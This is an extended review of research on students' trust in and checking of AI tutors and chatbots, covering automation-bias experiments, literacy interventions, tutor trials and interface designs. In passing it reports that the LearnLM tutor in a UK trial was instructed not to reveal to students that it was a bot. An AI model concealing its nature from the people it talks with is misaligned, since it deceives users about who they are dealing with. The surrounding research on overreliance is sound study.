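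If the lesson does carry over to AI reasoning, a student who learns that an AI accepted a false claim from a web page may read the next web page more carefully but still trust the AI's calculations. A student who catches an arithmetic error may start checking sums but not the claims the sums rely on. It is also harder to predict how broadly a student would generalize from one error, because a chatbot doesn't have separate alarms and diagnoses. The student might conclude that the AI is bad at percentages, bad at judging web pages, or unreliable in general.

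### How trust recovers

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. Everyone was again warned and told to cross-check every diagnosis. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

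Nine of the students who hadn't seen the aid fail before (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of those who had (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given beforehand made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected a longer run of good advice to make people more careless.

The early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid. Their trust rose again over the next 10 to 15 correct diagnoses, but never reached that of students who had not seen a failure. Their checking, however, stayed high during the longer sessions, when they looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students without an early failure. So a student who says they trust an AI again may still be checking it. But the longest sessions lasted two hours, so it is unclear whether the extra checking would last until the following week.

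Even the students without an early failure did far better than those in the 2008 experiment, where 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, possibly because the researchers admitted only students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis in earlier spacecraft experiments ranged from 21% to 75%, so no single figure can serve as an estimate for students using AI.

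Checking also didn't always work. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five appeared to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A student can also read every line of an AI's reasoning without taking it in, so counting how often students open it would be a poor measure of vigilance.

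### Why students may not learn from misses

Reichenbach and colleagues explain complacency with two feedback loops. Each time the aid is right, the person trusts it a little more and checks a little less. Nothing bad happens, which makes it easier to check even less the next time. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one than a single success.

The second loop works only if the person finds out about the failure. In the simulation, the alarm light stayed red after a wrong repair, and in the 2008 experiment, the experimenter told students about the faults they had overlooked. A student who is given the wrong answer of 110 by an AI gets no such signal. Until a teacher marks the homework, the answer seems like another success and may make the student trust the AI more. In the statistics lesson by Li and colleagues, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, so most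 of the chatbot's failures could have had this effect.

Another person can supply the missing feedback. Scientific American advises parents who see a suspicious AI summary to comment on it aloud and show how they would check the claim against other sources. The child also sees someone become suspicious unprompted, which the coping models in the fraction videos did not do.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

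Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. For example, in a study by Sarter and Schroeder that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft did worse than pilots without one when the aid gave wrong information. The pilots with the aid mostly followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

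In the spacecraft experiments, which Manzey helped to carry out, experience greatly reduced errors but did not prevent them all. Of the students who had experienced misses, 18.2% still overlooked the next one. The experiments therefore conflict less with this conclusion about prevention than they seem to. They fully support the part about instructions, since every student who made an error had received a warning.

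Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Students who have to learn the material and finish a worksheet while checking an AI also have to divide their attention.

### Rejecting an AI instead of checking it

A student who has seen an AI fail can respond by examining its next answer or by dismissing it. Only examining it gives the student a chance to get better at telling good answers from bad. Bahner and colleagues didn't measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so their results can't rule out that experiencing failures made students more dismissive as well as more careful.

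Asking people to be sceptical doesn't seem to help them tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from a German research centre, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate as they worked. Asking them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

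A small experiment in Estonia found something similar among students. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 students in their last year of high school eight mathematics puzzles designed for much younger students. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, and half of the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, about half of the students read a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The others read only a short general introduction. The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published averages:

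| Text the students read | Correct solutions accepted (H) | Wrong solutions accepted (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| AI literacy text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The text made students significantly more likely to reject correct solutions. They also accepted fewer wrong solutions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, students who read the text made the right decision about 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. Their criterion shifted towards rejection. Their sensitivity (d') appeared to fall, but with so few students, that could also be chance.

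Puppart and Aru consider whether the examples of mistakes put students off ChatGPT altogether. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who see an algorithm make an error may avoid it even when it would help them, an effect they called algorithm aversion. Puppart and Aru doubt that this explains their results, because a general aversion should also have reduced the share of wrong solutions that students accepted. But that share fell by 7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13, so a general aversion fits these data reasonably well.

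The students' decision times also fit a general tendency to reject. Students who spent longer on wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that fast thinking causes overreliance. But students who spent longer on correct solutions also rejected more of those, so telling students to slow down might not make them better judges.

Students accepted some glaring mistakes. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, GPT-4o's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted the answer. In the 144 decisions about wrong solutions, students accepted the solution 75 times. They rejected it the other 69 times, but then chose another wrong answer 47 times and reached the right answer only 22 times.

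The Estonian students received very little teaching, about three and a half extra minutes of reading. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments, by Chiang and Yin and by Morrill and Noetel, in which short texts reduced overreliance on AI advice. A brief text may therefore work in some settings, but this study gives schools no reason to rely on the one it tested.

### A warning about a tutor that made no mistakes

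An even shorter warning changed how students in Tokyo used a mathematics tutor, though not in an obviously useful way. For *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief recruited 270 seventh graders, 252 of whom were present for the study. The students solved systems of linear equations with help from Maddox, a cartoon fox. All of them saw a pop-up message telling them to read Maddox's messages carefully. Twelve randomly chosen students in each of the seven classes were also told that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about the guidance.

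Students who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 for the others. The warned students made about as many errors as the others and didn't take significantly longer. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that they may have asked for more hints because they doubted one and wanted another to clarify it, or because the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. The researchers also acknowledge that frequent requests can be a way to avoid thinking.

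None of these explanations involves checking Maddox against anything else. Another hint from the same tutor is weak evidence that the previous one was right. Maddox's messages were all correct because the researchers had written them in advance, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch a mistake. The effect on learning is also unknown, because class cancellations prevented many students from taking the final test.

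### Practice with weak answers

A longer lesson with practice had more promising results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) held a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The students learned why language models give wrong or incomplete answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a request would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the request if necessary.

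Two days later, 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 who hadn't solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these requests left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers didn't tell the students this. Workshop students used 51.5% of the incomplete requests as written, while the other students used 66.7%. When workshop students used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other students. Their final answers also scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

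This study comes closer than the other school studies to measuring a habit, because nobody told the students that some requests were faulty. But the questionnaire asked them to judge each of the chatbot's answers, which prompted some of the checking. The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the classes may have differed from the start, for example in science ability. They excluded 27 workshop students who were absent from the test and 19 students who didn't finish all six problems.

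The workshop seems to have taught students what to do about a weak answer more than how to recognise one. Clerc and colleagues measured how well students told complete requests from incomplete ones, and found a d' of 0.53 for workshop students and 0.28 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it, which is close to what Kubsch calls disposition.

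The students were looking for incomplete answers, not false ones. A vague answer is noticeably missing something, whereas "the two changes cancel" looks complete. The workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources or dealing with an AI that agrees too readily. If people mostly learn to look for the kind of failure they have practised with, these students may be no better at catching a mistake stated confidently.

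### Errors that students didn't know were planted

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) exposed students to chatbots that made confident mistakes. In their workshops, 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots, writing the instructions and adjusting traits such as how confident the chatbot sounded. When another model judged a student's instructions unclear, too general or inconsistent, the system secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. Middle- and high-school students saw the chatbot's reasoning next to its answers.

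After the workshops, these older students rated their awareness of AI errors more than one standard deviation higher than before. But the study had no comparison group, and the workshops also taught students about AI errors directly, so the planted errors may not have caused the rise. Students also reported for themselves whether they regularly check AI answers, which may not match what they do. The researchers didn't report how many planted errors students caught or whether students checked other chatbots more carefully afterwards.

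The design may also have wrongly taught students that good instructions prevent mistakes, because the planted errors stopped once a student's instructions were clear enough. One middle-school student told the chatbot always to double-check its information, and believed this had helped because the phrase "double check the information" then appeared in its reasoning. The extra rule may have reduced the errors, or it may have just made the instructions clear enough to switch off the planted ones. Either way, a line about checking in an AI's reasoning doesn't prove that it checked anything.

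### Errors that children can see for themselves

Students learn most easily from failures they can recognise without help. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* suggests that exposing children to "some nonsense" may prepare them for subtler misinformation. On this view, an app that filters out every error could weaken children's natural scepticism. The result supports the automation research, but only for errors that children can detect. An AI that made only subtle mistakes wouldn't give them this practice.

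Puzzles can make an AI's failures obvious. University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) describes a game in which children compare their solutions to visual puzzles with an AI's attempts. They can also ask the AI to explain its solution, and the explanation is often wrong even when the solution is right. This is useful for children to learn about AI reasoning, but they may learn only that AI is bad at this kind of puzzle. The game will also show fewer failures as models improve.

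Students who notice an error may not act on it. In *Trust issues*, a study of how adolescents judge websites, some participants identified which of two pages contained factual errors. But when choosing a page to rely on for new information, they picked the accurate one no more often than chance. A student could likewise remember that an AI got the price problem wrong and still accept its answer to the next question.

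## What trials of AI tutors show about learning and reliance

Most of the automation experiments lasted no more than a few hours. Trials of AI tutors follow students through weeks or months of ordinary lessons, and most then test the students without the AI. They are therefore better evidence about learning, but they provide little evidence about reliance. The main results of the five main trials discussed here don't include how often students checked the tutor's work or caught its mistakes. Students' chances of encountering a mistake also varied widely. In the earliest trial a chatbot got half of the problems wrong, and in another a teacher read every message before the student saw it.

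### GPT-4 in Turkish high schools

The best-known warning about AI tutors is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students had four 90-minute practice sessions on different mathematics topics. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to practise with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or only the textbook and other traditional resources. In each session, teachers first reviewed the topic with the whole class, then students practised, and finally everyone took a test without AI.

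Students with the plain version solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test. These are relative changes, so if the students without AI had solved 30 of 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, those with the plain version would have solved about 44 and scored about 50. Those with the tutor version would have solved about 68 and scored 60.

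The plain version also answered only half of the problems correctly, according to The Hechinger Report. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases and made arithmetic mistakes in 8%, so a student who read its steps would often have studied a method that doesn't work.

Students may therefore have scored lower on the test because they learned wrong methods from the AI, or because they copied its answers and missed the practice. Copying would have hurt them even if every answer had been right. The two explanations partly compete, because a student who copies an answer without reading the steps can't learn much from them, whether they are right or wrong.

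Bastani and colleagues favour copying as the explanation. Students often simply asked for the answer, using GPT-4 as what the researchers call a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students copied flawed answers onto their practice sheets without fully understanding the material. This is good evidence that copying happened, but it doesn't show how much of the 17% it explains. The tutor version can't separate the effect of copying from that of the chatbot's errors, because it withheld answers and also had the correct solutions, which kept its errors to a minimum. A fourth group with a plain chatbot that gave away correct answers would have separated the two. If that group had also done badly on the test, copying would have been enough to explain the harm.

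Later experiments suggest that free access to answers doesn't always do harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Access to AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain remained a week later. In an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke with 334 university students, those with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did 0.21 standard deviations better than those who had to read on their own first. Newer models may have made fewer errors, but these students were also older, and Fischer and colleagues paid theirs according to their exam results, which gave them less reason to copy.

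The abstract of the Turkish study says that learning matters partly because AI is fallible and users must check it. But the main outcomes were practice and test scores, which don't measure whether students checked the AI. A wrong answer on a practice sheet could come from a student who never checked it or from one who checked it and missed the error. The students' own impressions wouldn't have helped much, because those with the plain version didn't think it had made them learn less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done significantly better on the test when they hadn't.

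### A tutor with a teacher behind it

In a UK trial, students were much less likely to see an AI's mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Students who got the first question of a short unit wrong on the Eedi mathematics platform received help and tried again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get pre-written hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor who could approve, edit or replace every message it drafted.

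| Share of students who succeeded | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most informative about learning, because those students faced a new topic before receiving any help with it. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. But the next unit is a short-term test, and the design couldn't measure longer-term effects because most students in the tutoring group could get both kinds of chat.

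LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved 74.4% of them without edits. They changed the others mostly to adjust the conversation's pace or tone. A later review found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, whereas 7% of the feedback in the Munich statistics study was faulty.

That 0.1% is a minimum, because the reviewers looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so they would have missed any false statement that a tutor approved. If the tutors caught only 44% of the errors, as the experts in the EduPanel study did, LearnLM made about 11 errors instead of five, which is still only 0.3%.

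LearnLM's task was also easier than that of most chatbots. Its instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer and explanations of the likely misconception. A chatbot judging a web page for a student gets no comparable information. The instructions also told LearnLM to guide the student with short questions, and a message such as "What's 2x – 10x?" contains no claim that could be false.

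The trial therefore shows that a carefully prepared and supervised AI can teach well, but it can't show how students treat an AI's mistakes, because the tutors removed the ones they noticed. The trial also didn't measure whether students checked the messages they received. Students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but they couldn't tell which chats involved it, because the two kinds looked identical and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot.

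### Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a larger trial in which teachers guided the lessons but didn't approve each message from the AI. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms in each school and grade used Gemini's Guided Learning, which teaches through questions, in half of their mathematics lessons. The other classrooms continued with ordinary lessons. In lessons with Gemini, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

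Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more on a test written by an outside organisation, with an uncertainty range from 0.03 to 0.49. Contractor and Reyes note that students took this test without AI. The gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. It reflects the combined effect of lesson plans, pair work, class discussion and Gemini, so the trial can't show how much the AI contributed on its own. But teachers in both groups received the same training, so that can't explain the difference.

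Students who started with stronger mathematics skills benefited more. Assuming a linear relationship, students one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while those one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. This is consistent with knowledge helping students notice mistakes, but stronger students may also have read Gemini's messages more easily or been more motivated.

Students sought direct answers in only 5.0% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. Copying was therefore unlikely to be a problem, but these figures don't measure how carefully students checked what Gemini told them. A student can answer every one of Gemini's questions and still accept a false statement in one of them. The main results don't include Gemini's error rate or how often students challenged it. A partner or the class discussion could have caught some errors,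 but the trial doesn't report whether this happened.

### An AI tutor that students rarely used

Students who don't use an AI tutor can't become too reliant on it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades where students who were behind in mathematics would practise on Khan Academy, an online learning site, during daily remedial sessions. These students could ask for help from Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches without giving answers. Remedial students in the other grades had their usual lessons, often with different practice software.

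The program raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The gain per hour of practice was 0.0072 standard deviations, which is within the range an earlier study found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo (0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms). The scores therefore provide no evidence that the AI tutor added much.

The message records from the second year, which cover 563 students, help to explain why. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of what they wrote required little thought:

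| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task | 9.3% |

When Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, the records showed no detectable change in how often students used it.

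These records are the closest any of the five trials comes to observing reliance, but they don't measure whether students checked the tutor either. The categories describe what students wrote without recording whether Khanmigo was right, and no category covers messages that question the tutor. One suggested prompt, "Help me check my answer", asks the AI to check the student's work. Khan Academy also marks the exercises itself, so a student who followed a bad hint could find out quickly. Finding out would make the mistake less harmful, and people in the automation experiments needed this kind of feedback to learn from a failure.

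### Lower grades at a US university

An AI tutor could also lower grades without ever being wrong. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a randomized trial of access to an AI tutor built into courses at a large public US university, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all the courses, the estimated fall was 0.29 standard deviations, which is less certain (p < .10). Grades seemed to fall more for first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to university.

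Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have drawn students away from existing learning activities. A student might ask the tutor about a reading instead of doing it, and learn less even if the tutor's answer is perfect. But students who used the website less did not necessarily study less, and the fall in participation may not have caused the fall in grades. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could also have influenced the result.

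The main outcomes were grades and participation, so this trial can't show whether students trusted the tutor too much, either. Its result also isn't typical of universities. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts the fall in grades with the same researcher's more hopeful study of struggling middle-school students. An average effect of AI tutors wouldn't mean much when the tools, students and lessons differ so widely.

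### How often students bypass guidance

A tutor that gives hints protects students from copying only if they follow the hints. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, using 9,490 chats from nine collections. Some collections were benchmarks for developing and evaluating AI tutors, and in most of these an AI played the student. About 2,800 chats came from real students using chatbots.

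The AI model GPT-5-mini scored the student's uptake, meaning how far the student followed the tutor's guidance. A score of +1 means the student followed the guidance completely, for example by answering the tutor's question, and −1 means the student ignored it and steered the chat. Two human raters agreed with about 79% of the scores they reviewed.

| Kind of chat | Average uptake in each collection |
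|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Real students, chatbot designed to guide | 0.30, 0.36 and 0.68 |
| Real students, ordinary chatbot | −0.07 and −0.02 |

The 0.68 comes from a collection that its creators had filtered for effective use, so the two lower scores are probably more typical of chatbots designed to guide. Neagu and colleagues don't report what share of students bypassed the guidance, but their averages and spreads allow a rough estimate. If the scores followed a bell curve, students would have steered more than they followed in about 17% of chats in one of these two collections and 23% in the other, compared with about 52% in the larger collection from an ordinary chatbot. Many more students probably bypassed a hint at some point, because each score is an average over a whole chat.

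Bypassing a hint isn't necessarily a sign of overreliance. The researchers' conference poster includes a chat in which the AI gave a full solution and the student replied with their own working, perhaps to compare the two. That reply scored −1, the lowest possible, although a vigilant student should compare answers. In another chat, the tutor suggested the quadratic formula. The student asked whether a different method would work, and that question scored −0.5.

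High uptake can be a bad sign when the tutor is wrong. Suppose a tutor accepts the web page's claim about the price and asks, "Since the two changes cancel, what is 10% of 100?" A student who answers "10" would get a high uptake score, while a student who objects that the changes don't cancel would probably score lower. Uptake measures cooperation, which helps students learn when the tutor is right but also exposes them to its errors.

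### Why test scores can't separate vigilance from overreliance

A test taken without AI measures what a student knows, but it gives the student no AI output to accept or reject. Students can reach the same score in different ways. One who did well may have caught the tutor's mistakes or trusted a tutor that made none, while one who did badly may have believed false explanations, copied correct answers or hardly used the tutor.

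Differences in vigilance are hard to see in test scores because differences in effort can easily hide them. Suppose each of 100 test questions depends on one explanation from the tutor, and five of the explanations are wrong. A student who believes everything loses at most five points compared with an equally hard-working student who catches every mistake. But if copying makes a student who would have scored 70 learn only half as much, that student loses 35 points. At an error rate of 0.1%, as in the UK audit, catching every mistake would add only about a tenth of a point.

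Checking an AI tutor's explanations can also affect test scores even when the explanations contain no errors. It may raise scores by helping students understand the explanations, or lower them by taking time away from practice. So a tutor could make students better at judging AI without changing their test scores.

To separate these possibilities, a trial would need to record which of the tutor's messages were wrong and how students responded to both the wrong and the correct ones. Researchers could then calculate sensitivity and criterion alongside the test scores. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 papers that measure the causal effects of AI in education, up from 20 in its March review, so some trial may already have done this, though the five described here did not report it.

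Ordinary courses can collect much of the necessary data. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,235 submissions from a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where a GPT-4 tutor commented on code that had failed a test. An AI judge assessed whether each comment correctly located a mistake and whether the student acted on the comment in the next version of the code. Students could also rate the comments, and one of the five options was "misleading or wrong feedback".

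The researchers grouped that option with two milder ones as "not helpful" when they analysed what students found helpful. Keeping those ratings separate and comparing them with the judge's verdicts could show how often students recognised wrong feedback and how often they rejected correct feedback. Only about 38% of the submissions had ratings, and the automatic tests might have revealed some bad advice before students had to find it themselves. Still, the course asked students for this rating, which the large trials did not.

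## Designs that keep students checking

The tutors in these trials protected students mainly by withholding answers or by having a person read the AI's messages first. Other designs are meant to get students to do the checking themselves. Some change what happens before the student sees an answer, while others change the answer itself, how the reasoning is displayed, or what the student has to do afterwards. Researchers have tested many of these designs only on adults, and few of the tests measured both learning and checking.

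### Before the answer

A student who sees an AI's answer may consider only whether it sounds right. Cognitive forcing interrupts that quick judgement, for example by making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this on 199 US adults, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Sometimes the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. These three versions had similar results, so the table combines them:

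| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without an AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the totals imply that people chose correctly for about 72% of the other meals when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. With forcing, people seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. If a right choice on a meal where the AI was right counts as accepting its advice, a rough estimate is that forcing made people less inclined to accept advice (c moves from about −0.5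 to −0.2) and also a little better at judging it (d' rises from about 0.2 to 0.5).

Forcing made the system seem more complex, and it most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. People who trusted the AI or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. User ratings would therefore be a poor way to choose between such designs.

Making students attempt a problem first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, but it can reinforce a mistake if the AI makes the same one. A student who believes the two price changes cancel will write down 110, see the AI reach 110 too, and take that as confirmation. Similarly, the programming students whose wrong answers the grader approved did badly on the next version of the problem.

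*Thinking Twice* (2026) describes an experiment using puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Some participants could choose whether to try the puzzle alone before getting help from ChatGPT. A student who is sure of the tempting answer gains little from trying it alone first, and a student in a hurry can skip that step.

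A course can require students to attempt homework on their own by having the AI comment only after they submit it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) examines this arrangement in a course on mathematical proofs. Some students will get stuck without earlier help, but too much help does their thinking for them. Koedinger and Aleven call this tradeoff the assistance dilemma.

Asking students what the AI has assumed may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Prompts about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental load, although people thought "what if" prompts were more helpful. The study used writing plans rather than mathematical solutions, but its result suits the price problem well because the only false line in the reasoning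 that leads to 110 is an assumption. A student who has to pick out that assumption will at least look at the line that contains the error.

Another approach is to show students how they have been using the AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 UK adults practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. Between exercises, some saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. Those who saw feedback requested full answers on about 12% of exercises, versus 16% without it, and scored about 66% on the test, versus 60%. Offering points for using less help did not significantly change either result.

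The evidence that the feedback helps is fairly weak. The tests only just reached statistical significance, and they were one-sided, so they looked only for a change in the predicted direction. People who practised without any AI scored 65%, so the feedback may have prevented a drop in scores rather than improved them. The experiment also measured how much of the work people handed over, not whether they noticed when the assistant was wrong, and a student who stopped requesting full answers could still believe every hint.

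### In the answer

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, another quasi-experimental study, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up their statistics lesson by changing how the chatbot wrote. With shorter replies, learners detected more of its errors in logic but didn't consult other resources more. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

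Shorter replies probably help because a learner has fewer sentences to remember while looking for a contradiction. But a reply can be short because it leaves out a step, and the crowd workers who read moral arguments missed that kind of error most often. In the price problem, a good short answer would drop the repetition but keep the line "since the two changes cancel", because a student can test it.

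The mixed effects of constant uncertainty make sense, because a warning on every answer doesn't tell the student which answers to check. Suppose a share e of an AI's answers is wrong, and the AI attaches a warning to a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. The chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is then:

ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

If every answer carries a warning, the chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is the same as the overall error rate. If instead 10% of answers are wrong and the AI warns about 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, an answer with a warning has a 40% chance of being wrong, and an answer without one has about a 5% chance.

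Selective warnings are more useful to a student who has time to check only some answers. Out of 100 answers, the selective AI would attach warnings to 15, including six of the ten that are wrong. A student who checked those 15 could catch all six. If all 100 answers carried the same warning, a student who checked 15 at random would come across only one or two errors on average.

A constant warning can still correct students who thought the AI was never wrong. But it mostly makes students more reluctant to accept anything, so they reject some good explanations too. Li and colleagues conclude that chatbots need more credible signals, and that learners need something to keep them engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

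Other research also favours specific warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people who use AI for tasks, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Cabrera and colleagues found that describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

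For the price problem, a specific warning such as "This answer relies on the web page's claim that the changes cancel, which I haven't tested" would give the student one thing to check. But to produce this warning, the AI has to detect that it has relied on an untested claim, and a model that can do this reliably could usually test the claim itself.

### In the display of the trace

Students can't check a reasoning trace if they give up on reading it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users inspected a faulty trace. They complained that such traces were too long, lacked summaries and jumped around, so they couldn't connect conclusions to the statements behind them. Researchers have built displays to address these problems.

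In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a second model to divide a reasoning trace into phases, such as the initial solution and later checks, and to summarise each phase. Readers see the summaries first and can click through to the original text. In a test, 18 people each read three traces from DeepSeek-R1, one as plain text, which one participant called "a book without chapters", and one in each of two versions of the display.

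The displays helped people follow what the model did. Their descriptions of its strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either display, compared with 1 for plain text, and they found the version with nested boxes significantly less work. But they didn't finish significantly faster or judge the answers better. With plain text, 17 of the 18 correctly judged whether the answer was right, compared with 17 and 16 with the displays. The problems were so easy that they left almost no room for improvement. One asked how many clips somebody sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

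Several participants said the clearer layout made them more confident. On a harder problem, that confidence would also carry a risk. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said a trace had helped them understand the AI's answer judged that answer less accurately. A display that makes reasoning easier to follow could also make it easier to accept a false premise.

Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, also looks for the errors. It splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier statements each one depends on. It then checks factual claims by searching the web and logical steps with a program for formal logic. It marks suspected errors in red, along with the links to later steps that rely on them. In the price problem, a student would see that the tax calculation is correct but depends on the false claim that the changes cancel, a connection that a line-by-line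 check misses.

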